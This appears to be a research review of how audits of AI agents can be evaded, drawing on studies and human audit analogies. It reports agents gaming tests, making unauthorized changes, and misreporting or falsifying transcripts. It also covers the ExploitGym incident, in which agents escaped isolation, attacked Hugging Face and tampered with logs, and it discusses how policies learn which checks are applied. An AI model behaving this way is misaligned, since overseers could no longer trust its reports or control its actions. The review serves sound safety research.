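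Zhong and colleagues found that how often models cheat can depend strongly on the instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. The wording mattered less on the harder SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54 to 66 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55 percent. Because the study tested finished models, its results can't show whether training caused the cheating.

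One result fits an explanation based on rewards. On the short problems, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85 percent of the tasks when told only to write code that met the specification, with no mention of passing the tests. Training that rewarded passing tests could produce this habit, but the models might also have treated the tests as evidence of what the user really wanted.

OpenAI's models cheated much less when they could hand a faulty task back to a person. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Training agents on a task with a faulty test and no such option would be risky, because every honest attempt would fail and only cheating could earn a reward. Even a rare shortcut could then become common, as the calculation in the previous section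 shows.

Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same agent setup. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts:

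| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

An evaluator who looked only at task scores would have arrived at the figure in the last row, more than 20 times the standard estimate. Excluding the cheating attempts does not solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Even 11.3 hours may be too high, since any cheating METR failed to detect still counts as success.

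METR could see much of this behavior because the model was fairly open about it. OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, to give the model less reason to hide its intentions. In that respect, the chain of thought served as a held-out dimension. METR regards the visible misbehavior as a good sign about OpenAI's ability to catch worse problems. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to evade detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported to METR already involved attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

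In a progress report dated the same month, METR (2026) reports more broadly that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Rewarding apparent success could cause this. But honest success is also rarer on hard tasks, so cheating would account for a larger share of successes there even if no reward had encouraged it.

### Damage alongside a finished task

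A check of the requested result does not cover the agent's other changes. Suppose a user wants a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the material on a second run. The agent's script prevents duplication by emptying the source file after copying it. The merged file is correct, but the source file's contents are gone. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this "harmful success" in *VeriHarm-Bench*, a benchmark they built in November 2026 to measure it.

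The benchmark began with 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks that already had correctness tests. A language model changed each task slightly, either by leaving something unspecified or by giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a second test to detect one particular harm, such as a deleted file or a loosened permission. An agent then attempted the task without seeing either test. Unless the agent both completed the task and caused the harm, the first model used the results to revise the task and the harm test, proposing at most five versions in total. The search produced 1,046 tasks. Two models rated them on realism, the accuracy of the harm test and other criteria, and the 150 rated highest became the benchmark.

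Chen and colleagues then tested four stronger models that had played no part in building it:

| Model | Task completed | Completed with the harm | Completed without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

About three in five of the successful runs caused the harm, and the task scores alone would not have revealed it. However, Chen and colleagues kept only tasks where an agent had already done damage, so this is not the rate to expect in everyday work. The results show that stronger models repeat many of weaker models' mistakes.

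The harm tests seem reasonably sound. Three people reviewed 25 tasks sampled from the benchmark. For 84 percent of those tasks, at least two reviewers agreed that the request was realistic and that the test correctly checked for a harm the user would not expect. Each test covers only one kind of harm, so the agents may have caused other damage that the benchmark did not count.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Its designers built a trap into every task but did not search for tasks that models fail. For each task, they listed the changes the user had authorized. A program replays the agent's successful tool calls from the starting state, checks whether the agent reached the goal, and flags every change not on the list. For example, if the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about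 an outage, the agent may send the reply but may not comment on the linked internal ticket.

Eleven models attempted each task once and made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs. Among runs that reached the goal, the share was 12.8 percent. That figure overstates the problem because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent was supposed to ask before changing anything but the program counted the goal as reached whatever the agent did. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

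The list of authorized changes is also stricter than some users would be. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark reviewed a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those, but could not settle some others. If only changes visible outside the workspace count, the overall rate falls from 15.2 to 7.6 percent.

SABENCH offers some evidence on whether interactions between tools create extra risks. Agents made unauthorized changes in 9.4 percent of runs when the record they had to change stood mostly alone, 21.0 percent when related records were spread over several tools, and 22.1 percent when the record belonged to a linked group such as an email thread or a series of meetings. Links between records may therefore matter more than the number of tools. However, the three categories contained different tasks, so something else about the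 tasks could explain the differences.

### Does training cause the damage?

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal in SABENCH about equally often (87.6 and 88.1 percent of runs), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent. Skill at completing tasks can't explain that difference. The developers' training choices might, but neither SABENCH nor VeriHarm-Bench can confirm this because both compare finished models.

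In an experiment with prompts, a policy of confirming before acting reduced three models' unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent, but it also lowered the share of goals they reached by 13 to 17 percentage points. A reward for reaching goals would capture that decline but not the reduction in unauthorized changes. Training on such a reward would tend to remove any habit a model already had of checking with the user.

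The undo test from the first section helps with individual cases, but its result depends on how many times the judge runs the merging script. If the judge runs it once, restoring the emptied file doesn't change the score, so emptying the file didn't contribute to the reward. If the judge runs it twice, restoring the file between runs makes the script append the same material again and fail. In that case, emptying the file did contribute to the reward, and training would encourage it.

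The extra comment on a support ticket, by contrast, uses a step and does nothing for the goal, so a reward for reaching goals should, if anything, discourage it. Drift or earlier training that rewarded thorough and helpful answers could explain it.

Researchers could use Chen and colleagues' paired tests in a more direct experiment. They could train a model on the task tests alone and run the harm tests at every checkpoint, without using the harm results in training. If harm became more common among successful runs, but not in a control model trained with random rewards, training pressure would be the likely cause. If the rate stayed flat, the harm was probably present before the first measurement.

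### Comparing a system before and after

An auditor can find side effects by recording a system's state before and after a run and listing the differences. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes such a comparison, which covers the stored data, users' permissions, and settings such as how long the database keeps its records. The agent's own account never counts as evidence. Before the experiment, the researchers deliberately damaged each type of database to make sure the comparison would detect the damage. They also tried to recover any lost data with the database's own tools. The main score counts only the losses that remained, which separates permanent damage from mistakes that an administrator could reverse.

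An auditor still has to decide which differences the task justified. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) uses a list of permitted changes for each task. The list for correcting the price on a contract has one rule. In another task, the agent receives a legitimate request to reopen an incident and a request to advance a change that lacks a required authorization. A success check that only counted completed requests would give the highest score to an agent that did both.

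An agent may cause damage on only some of its attempts at a task, so an auditor who watches one attempt can miss it, just as a small sample of transcripts can miss a rare deletion. SABENCH runs each model once per task, which is enough to estimate an average over many tasks but gives little evidence about whether any particular task is safe.

Running more attempts doesn't help if the comparison cannot detect the damage. Chen and colleagues note that their harm tests miss a permission that an agent loosens and later restores, because the final state looks normal. Copying private data leaves the original unchanged, so a comparison of the database would not reveal the copying. The database researchers had planned to measure whether agents leaked protected data into their output, but they did not build that part of the scoring, so they report no result for it.

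A record of tool calls, like the one SABENCH uses, can cover some of these gaps:

| Event | Test of the requested result | State before and after | Record of tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes an unrelated file | Usually missed | Detected | Detected if the record includes the deletion |
| The agent loosens a permission and restores it | Usually missed | Missed | Detected if the record includes both changes |
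| The agent sends private data to an outside server | Usually missed | Usually missed | Detected if the record includes the transfer |
| A program started by the agent deletes a file after the final check | Missed | Missed | May show only that the program started |

### Tool calls that leave no entry in the log

To open a file or contact a server, a language model must write a request, which a surrounding program, often called a harness, carries out. The harness returns the result to the model and usually logs each request and its result. The agent may also write a separate summary of its work for the user, which can omit or misstate things that the log contains.

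A log can be incomplete even if every entry is accurate. One logged command may start a script that takes hundreds of further actions, none of them logged. If the agent's environment resets or the run ends abruptly, recent entries may be lost. An agent that gains control of part of the system that executes its requests could also make log entries differ from what happened.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found both missing and false entries when they examined an incident at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way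 to communicate through a shared software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, much as GPT-5 did in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Their attempts to learn how the scorer worked led to the attack on Hugging Face and to their interest in falsifying the transcripts.

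In the investigators' collection of about 1,300 transcripts, at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record. At least 96 transcripts (over 7 percent) contained entries that did not match what had happened. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests of the method, and they saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier entries. In the cases they saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler falsifications meant to be harder to detect.

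Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of resets. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. They estimate that the transcripts include slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board during the week they studied.

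Auditors could use the same check elsewhere by sampling events from a record the agent does not control, such as the log of a file server or network gateway, and counting how many also appear in the agent's own log. The result covers only the kinds of activity that the independent record captures. The agents in this incident also passed some information through outside services, which would not appear on the board.

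Another weakness of the investigation was its heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. The three investigators used it to analyze the material because there was far too much for them to read. They checked its work where they could and noticed no lies, but they acknowledge that they might have missed some.

False reports to the user are a separate problem from false log entries, and there is less evidence on how often agents misstate which tools they used. METR lists concealing misbehavior among GPT-5.6 Sol's faults but gives no rate for it. The database researchers could measure the accuracy of the agent's report because they had a separate record of what had changed. Measuring false reports of tool use would similarly require comparing each claim in an agent's summary with a log that the agent could not alter.

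OpenAI's training may have contributed to the use of the message board, but the investigation did not cover how the behavior arose. According to an OpenAI presentation cited by Wijk and colleagues, agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May. If the boards helped those agents earn higher scores, training would have reinforced their use. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted requests from other agents so readily. But an agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for help even if training never rewarded it for using a board. OpenAI could test these explanations by comparing training scores with and without access to a board, and checking whether later checkpoints used the boards more often under the same conditions.

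METR is asking for more investigations of this kind. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and study how the agents' motives arose from training and deployment. It would prefer that independent researchers lead the work or at least review it.

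## How could a policy learn which dimensions are inspected?

Many agents in the ExploitGym incident reasoned about what the scorer would read. A policy can also adapt to inspections without such reasoning, because training reinforces behavior that earns reward and is never penalized. Suppose auditors penalize every unwanted file deletion they find but never look at network traffic. Training then makes deletions rarer, but it makes sending data to an outside service more common if that helps the agent pass its tests. The agent ends up behaving as if it knew what the auditors check, even though it may have no information about them.

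This matters when the auditors change what they check. An agent shaped only by past penalties will show its network habit to the first auditor who looks for it, but one that responds to signs of inspection might not show it.

A policy can get information about inspections from the reward, developers' choices after an audit, text in the training data, and signs that a task is a test.

### Penalties in the reward

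Suppose auditors check a dimension in an average of one attempt out of every 1,000, chosen at random, and subtract a penalty from the reward when they find a flaw. In a run of 1,000 attempts, there is a 37 percent chance that they never check. Audits this rare have almost no influence on a short run, so the judge's reward almost entirely determines the policy's behavior on that dimension.

In a run of 100,000 attempts, the auditors check about 100 of them. If the flaw appears in 1 percent of attempts, there will be about 1,000 flawed attempts, and the auditors will catch about one. The other 999 keep the extra reward from the flaw. If that reward is 0.25 per attempt, the penalty has to be about 250 to offset the total. With a smaller penalty, a longer run strengthens the flaw more reliably, even though the auditors catch more flawed attempts.

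Even a penalty of 250 may not be enough. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several answers to the same prompt, usually divides the distance between each answer's score and the group average by the spread of scores in the group. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limits the downward push on any one answer to (K − 1)/√K, where K is the number of answers in the group. For 16 answers the limit is 3.75, however large the penalty. If four of the 16 exploit the tests and the rest fail, each uncaught exploit gets an upward push of about 1.7. At one check per 1,000, the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones by roughly 450 to 1.

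Li and colleagues also tested much more frequent audits, using a complete set of tests as the auditor. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems where an answer could exploit the grading by supplying its own testing function. At the start, about a quarter of the answers did this. The reward was 3.5 for a pass, 0.5 for an ordinary failure, and −2.5 for an exploit that the audit caught.

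Auditing a random third of the passing answers did little to reduce exploits. In the last ten of 40 training steps, 46 to 56 percent of answers were exploits, compared with 53 percent in a run without audits. Exploits persisted because, even with a one-in-three chance of an audit, they earned an average reward of about 1.5, three times that of a failure. With this penalty, random audits would have to cover half of the passing answers to lower an exploit's average reward to that of a failure.

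Targeted audits worked much better. An uncaught exploit is reinforced most strongly when few other answers in its group pass, so Li and colleagues audited those groups first. Exploits almost disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs, and the audits needed only about half as many checks. But when the budget fell to a tenth of the passing answers, 40 to 45 percent of answers late in training were exploits, even with targeting. A heavier penalty at that budget cut exploits to 2 percent around the middle of the run, and a developer who stopped there would have thought the audits had succeeded. Exploits then rose to 10 percent by the end of the run and to 45 percent within ten steps of further training.

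The successful audits also changed a behavior that they did not penalize. Answers that supplied their own testing function but still solved the problem kept their full reward. Yet fewer than 0.4 percent of late answers supplied such a function under targeted audits, compared with 84 to 95 percent when the researchers audited groups in random order. A penalty can therefore change behavior on an unpenalized dimension that is closely linked to the penalized one.

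Without audits, the training record contains no information about which accepted answers are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing a case where every answer the automatic check accepts is correct with one where some are wrong. If the check accepts the same answers in both cases, the scores and training updates are also the same, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two. The proof assumes that nobody reads the answers and judges whether they are correct, since that would be an audit. The paper also shows that corrections based on audits reduce errors only if they outweigh the pressure toward errors from the ordinary reward.

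The theory behind this channel is solid, but the experiments are narrow. Li and colleagues used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and their runs began after the exploit had become common. Developers can close the channel by keeping audit results out of the reward, but then the reward doesn't penalize the flaw. To correct it through the reward, they must audit often enough, or in the right places, to stop the flaw from increasing expected reward.

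### Developers' choices after an audit

When developers use audit results to choose checkpoints or rewrite rubrics, they pass some of that information to the policy, even if the results never enter the reward. After several rounds, the selected policy is likely to have few of the faults that auditors check for, regardless of whether its other faults have become more or less common.

Audit results also become less reliable as developers use them to choose between checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have the same flaw in 10 percent of their runs, and auditors examine 200 runs of each. By luck alone, the checkpoint that looks best will appear to have the flaw in only about 6 percent of its runs. If developers choose that checkpoint because of its low rate, the 6 percent figure is a biased estimate, and they would need a fresh sample of its runs to get an unbiased one.

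*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens when analysts repeatedly reuse the same sample. Machine-learning researchers often test a model on a holdout set, which is data they didn't use to train it. The first test is fair because the model doesn't depend on the holdout set. Once researchers change the model in response to the result, the next version does depend on the holdout set.

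One of their arguments is based on how much information has leaked. If developers have received k yes-or-no answers from an audit sample, there are at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers, each of which could have led to a different model. If the chance of a misleading result is at most β for each of these models, the chance for the model the developers end up with is at most 2ᵏ × β.

With 200 audited runs, a standard inequality shows that the chance of misjudging a flaw's frequency by more than 10 percentage points is at most 3.7 percent. Each earlier yes-or-no answer from the same sample doubles this limit, so it is 7.3 percent after one answer and over 100 percent after five, which guarantees nothing. With 1,000 runs, the limit is still below half a percent after 20 answers. These are worst cases, and the real risk may be far smaller. But a detailed audit report can contain much more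 information than 20 yes-or-no answers, so rewriting a rubric around it can quickly make the guarantee useless.

Dwork and colleagues also offer Thresholdout, a method for safely reusing a holdout set. When a result on the training data is close to the result on the holdout set, the analyst learns only that the two agree. When they differ, the analyst receives a value with random noise added. The analyst can ask a very large number of questions, as long as only a limited number reveal a disagreement.

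Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, give a bound on how far repeated audits can overstate progress. In their scheme, an agent earns reward when its error on a fixed set of audit items falls and loses the same amount when the error rises. The changes along the way cancel out, so the total reward depends only on the first and last models. It can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between measured and true error for any model that training could produce. With N possible models, n audit items and an error between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability 1 − δ:

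Δ ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Mittal and Gupta apply this to prediction errors, but the proof works for any bounded measure, including how often a flaw appears. With 1,000 audit tasks and a δ of 0.05, the audits can overstate the improvement by at most about 12 percentage points if developers compare 20 checkpoints that they fixed in advance. If 20 yes-or-no answers influence the training, about a million final models are possible, and the limit rises to about 19 points. Such a bound could rule out large errors, but it is too loose to confirm a small improvement.

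The bound becomes useless if training can produce a model that memorizes the audit items. Mittal and Gupta simulated an attacker who could request 8,000 exact scores on a set of 200 items. The apparent improvement exceeded the true one by 3.24 units, about twice what the bound allows for 8,000 models fixed in advance, and this happened in all 20 trials. Rounding the scores, drawing a new subsample for each request, and enlarging the set to 3,200 items each kept the gap within the bound.

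Work on other kinds of audit supports the same caution. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) warns that reusing data across audits of AI systems invalidates basic statistical guarantees. *AuditLock* (2026), a study of audits of synthetic data sets, finds that reuse without limits or records voids the original guarantee. But analysts can keep a guarantee if they declare a limited list of possible changes in advance and account for every option on it. For a developer, this would mean deciding before the audit which results would lead to which changes.

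None of these methods protects an uninspected dimension. Fresh tasks prevent developers from fitting the policy to the old ones, but if the auditors still check only files, choosing the best checkpoint selects for care with files, not for care with the network. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their bound doesn't show whether an audit covers everything that matters.

The statistical case for this channel is strong, but neither Dwork and colleagues nor Mittal and Gupta measured how much information leaks through it when developers train a large language model. Developers can reduce the leak by using fresh tasks for each decision, asking auditors for brief verdicts, and recording how often they act on those verdicts. To stop the leak for a particular dimension, they have to hold that dimension out of release decisions as well as training.

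### Text about how models are scored

Some of a language model's training text may describe how developers score or audit models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the effects of such descriptions. They invented 52 errors in reward models, which are models trained to imitate human ratings. One error was rating recipes higher if they contained chocolate, even where chocolate didn't belong. The researchers used a language model to generate about 520,000 documents that presented the errors as findings of a fictional Oxford study, and then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them.

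Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning, using a simulated reward model that had those errors. They held out the other five, which included giving higher scores to Spanish answers with color words and lower scores to any mention of climate change. To keep these five out of the example answers, they removed every conversation that an automatic classifier flagged as one where any of them could apply.

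The researchers measured how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity:

| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because some responses show the behavior anyway, as when a recipe happens to contain chocolate. Exploitation of the held-out errors more than doubled, although the reward model neither rewarded nor penalized it. When the researchers skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training, the rate rose only from 17 to 20 percent, so the large increase depended on the documents. The documents alone had little effect, perhaps because the researchers had trained the model to associate them with a special tag absent from ordinary conversations. In a version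 without the tag, the documents alone did increase exploitation.

The classifier made a few mistakes, so some example answers exploited held-out errors. Marks and colleagues therefore ran another version without example answers, and exploitation of the held-out errors still rose. They acknowledge that this may have happened because reinforcement learning rewarded answers that happened to combine a held-out error with a trained one. Most documents focused on a single error, so they doubt that the model linked the two kinds of error merely because documents mentioned them together. If the model did link them, they think it more likely that it associated both with pleasing reward models in general. They also repeated the main experiment with two other choices of held-out errors and got similar results.

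The experiment is good evidence that a policy can apply a scoring rule it has only read about, but it is indirect evidence about audits. The documents described what a judge rewards rather than what auditors check, and did so far more explicitly and repeatedly than ordinary text is likely to. A policy might use information about audits in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

Developers can limit what a policy learns about inspection by keeping rubrics, audit plans and audit reports out of the training data. Marks and colleagues' study suggests that developers can find such material. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to training data all found the documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts they received, and one researcher needed 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed after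 more than 70 hours of combined work. Less explicit descriptions would probably be harder to find. Correcting known errors in the judge should also help, since the sharp rise in the main experiment came only after the model had learned to exploit some of them.

### Signs that a task is a test

Finally, clues in the task itself, such as an unusually neat codebase or an implausible emergency, may reveal that it is part of an audit. A policy that responds to such clues could behave better in the audit than in real use. The clues mainly indicate when auditors are watching, but they can also indicate what they are inspecting. For example, a programming task with an impossible test suggests an audit for cheating.

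Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily a language model could tell audits from real use. They ran the audits with Petri, a system in which one language model invents a situation and tests another model in it. A judge model then compared the transcript of an audit with one of real programming work and had to identify the audit. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose wrongly, and it would be about 50 percent if the two were indistinguishable.

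The researchers ran 50 audits across five scenarios. In each scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to fix a program with an impossible test and told not to change the tests. The realism win rate was 4.6 percent when Petri generated everything itself and 32.8 percent when it could draw on real instructions, tool descriptions and codebases.

Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. It may not have responded to the clues, or the improved audits may still have been too easy to recognize. A sample of about 50 audits per condition could also miss a difference of ten percentage points. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large. Kissane and colleagues consider these results preliminary and suggest that some models might change their behavior only when they are almost certain whether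 a situation is real.

A low realism win rate does not prove that the tested model recognized the audit, either. The judge knew that one of the two transcripts was a test and could compare them, whereas the tested model saw only its own task. The rate also depends on which judge is used and which real transcripts are compared. There were only 25 real transcripts, all from one researcher's work.

Another way to measure recognition is to count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, but a model might recognize a test without mentioning it. Models also sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one. When Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real users, the models raised the possibility of a test in about 1 percent of responses. Sonnet 4.5 also confidently labeled some transcripts of ordinary programming work as tests.

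There is fairly strong evidence that a language model can distinguish audits from real use on programming tasks, but these experiments provide weak evidence that this changes how often models cheat. More realistic materials can make an audit harder to recognize, but the scenario itself may still look like a test. In an audit where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with real materials alone. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0 percent, and adding the real materials to the rewritten scenario raised it to 19.3 percent.

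Auditors could avoid the problem by examining real use instead of inventing tests. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes that an auditor secretly choose a random sample of future cases and publish a cryptographic commitment to it, which fixes the choice without revealing it. The auditor assesses the cases afterward and discloses the sample so that others can check nobody changed it. The system cannot tell which cases are in the sample, so its expected failure rate is the same there as in the rest of its use.

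In theory, that would close the channel for ordinary use. But a random sample of real cases may contain no rare emergencies, and auditors can't wait for a dangerous one to occur. They still need artificial tests for emergencies, which are the hardest situations to simulate realistically.

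## What have audits of schools, firms and care providers shown?

Governments have audited people and organizations for far longer than developers have audited language models, and researchers have sometimes measured behavior that the auditors ignored. Their studies test whether penalizing misconduct on one dimension moves it to another, which is called substitution, and whether people take advantage of checks they can predict.

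### Does misconduct move to unchecked dimensions?

Firms in Ecuador pay tax on their profits, so they can lower their bills by understating revenue or overstating costs. In 2011 and 2012, the tax authority compared firms' reported revenue with other records, such as credit card sales and purchases reported by their customers. It then e-mailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported too little revenue, asking them to correct past returns. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied what the firms did next. The years covered by those returns were already over, so the firms could change only their reports.

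Between 11 and 19 percent of the notified firms filed a corrected return, depending on the tax year. When the notice stated how much revenue the authority had found, firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between their figure and the authority's, but they also added 96 cents of costs for each dollar of new revenue. With a gap of $100,000, a typical firm would have reported another $93,000 of revenue and about $89,000 of costs, leaving less than $4,000 of extra profit to tax. Firms most often changed the line for "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority could hardly verify without a full audit. If the firms that filed corrections had matched the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else, they would have owed about $23 million more, but the notices brought in about $2 million.

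Some of the added costs may have been genuine. Carrillo and colleagues argue that a firm trying to avoid attention has a reason to leave out real costs as well as revenue, so that it looks small. But honest correction can't easily explain the whole pattern. Of the firms that raised their revenue, 38 percent had originally reported none, and many added almost exactly as much in costs as in revenue. The study had no randomized control group, though firms that received no notice almost never amended their returns.

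The wording of the notices also seems to have mattered. In the round covering 2008 returns, the authority didn't state how much revenue it had found, and firms added only 36 cents per dollar of the gap. In the later rounds, 36 percent of the firms that filed corrections matched the stated amount exactly. The comparison is imperfect because the authority had selected firms somewhat differently for the 2008 round, but it suggests that firms admitted little more than the authority had shown it knew.

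In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) offers stronger evidence about the effect of audits because he assigned them at random. His experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages about to build a road with government money. Before construction, some villages learned that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project, while the others kept the usual chance of about 4 percent. After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to estimate the materials used, checked local prices and asked villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

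In villages without the extra audits, about 28 percent of the spending was missing. The audits reduced this by about 8 percentage points, although one of Olken's statistical models gave a less certain reduction of about 5 points.

The auditors inspected the accounts and the road but did not check who had worked on it. In a household survey, about 30 percent of households had a member who did paid work on the project. In audited villages, this share rose by 8 percentage points for relatives of village officials and by 14 points for relatives of the project's head, compared with other households.

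The increased hiring of relatives could be favoritism replacing theft, but officials expecting an audit might instead hire relatives because they trust them to work well. Olken reasoned that trust should also favor villagers with many social ties, yet the audits did not significantly increase hiring among them. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He considers this evidence of favoritism suggestive but not definitive. Even if officials were favoring relatives, this only partly replaced the theft, since less money went missing and the relatives did work on the road.

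Other dimensions did not get worse. Reported prices for materials and labor stayed close to actual local prices whether or not a village expected an audit. Auditors can check the price of gravel much more easily than the quantity under a road, so theft was harder to hide by inflating prices. Aspects of construction quality that cost little, such as how firmly the builders compacted the surface, did not change either.

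In a second experiment, Olken sent hundreds of invitations to village meetings where officials had to account for the money. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, and missing materials showed no clear change. The result for materials is only weak evidence against substitution from wages to materials. Materials made up 68 percent of road spending and unskilled labor only 20 percent, so a rise of 4 to 6 points in missing materials would have canceled the savings on wages. The estimates for materials have a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too wide to rule out such a rise.

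Carrillo and colleagues also cite a study by Yang of customs duties in the Philippines, where enforcement against one method of avoidance prompted a shift to another. Substitution is therefore a risk, but its extent varies widely. It was almost complete in Ecuador, where each dollar of reported cost cancels a dollar of reported revenue and is easy to add. Giving a relative a job is a much poorer substitute for stealing cash. For a coding agent, special-casing the tests resembles the Ecuadorian case, because it earns the same reward as editing them. If auditors penalize only the edits, they should expect special-casing to increase.

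### Do people take advantage of predictable checks?

A check can be predictable in its timing or, as with school tests, in its content. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, analyzed individual questions from mathematics and English tests in three American states. Each state had a long list of standards, but its tests repeatedly covered some and consistently left out others. Students did better on questions about the standards that earlier tests had emphasized more. This suggests that teachers had concentrated on what they expected to be tested, though they may also have spent more time on those standards because they considered them important. In either case, a score based mainly on the familiar standards is a poor measure of how well students meet the ones the test leaves out.

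Inspections of nursing homes in the United States are unannounced, but they happen about once a year, and 74 percent take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one, so homes can roughly predict the next one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, used daily payroll records and data on patients' care to measure each home's effort between inspections. Effort stayed somewhat higher for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check whether the home had corrected its faults. It was lowest in the middle of the cycle and rose again as the next inspection approached. It rose sooner in states with shorter cycles, which is good evidence that homes were responding to the risk of inspection.

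Patients' survival followed a similar pattern. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that an increase in effort of one standard deviation, relative to a home's usual variation, lowers mortality by 5.4 percent. Predicted survival, based on patients' condition before admission, hardly changed over the cycle, which suggests that homes did not produce this pattern by admitting healthier patients at certain times. Most of the change in survival was among patients in their first 90 days, and survival among longer-term residents varied little.

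Gandhi and colleagues then used a model to simulate other schedules. They estimate that the threat of inspection currently saves 886 lives a year. Unpredictable timing would save 10 percent more without any additional inspections, while perfectly regular timing would save 12.9 percent fewer. In a 2025 version of the work, they equated unpredictability with 12 percent more inspections, compared with 10 percent in the later version. A small drawback of unpredictable timing is that regulators would have 2.7 percent less information about quality in an average week. All these figures depend on the model, since the study did not trial random timing.

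Some responses to inspection are much briefer. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender (2025) found that nursing homes increased staff hours during an inspection and returned to their earlier staffing as soon as it ended, according to a summary by the Center for Medicare Advocacy. The resulting ratings are therefore a poor guide to a home's absolute quality, but Chen and Dillender found that they still predict which homes are better than others. By analogy, auditors might still be able to rank two checkpoints when audit results make both look better than they are, as long as the two are about equally good at recognizing an audit.

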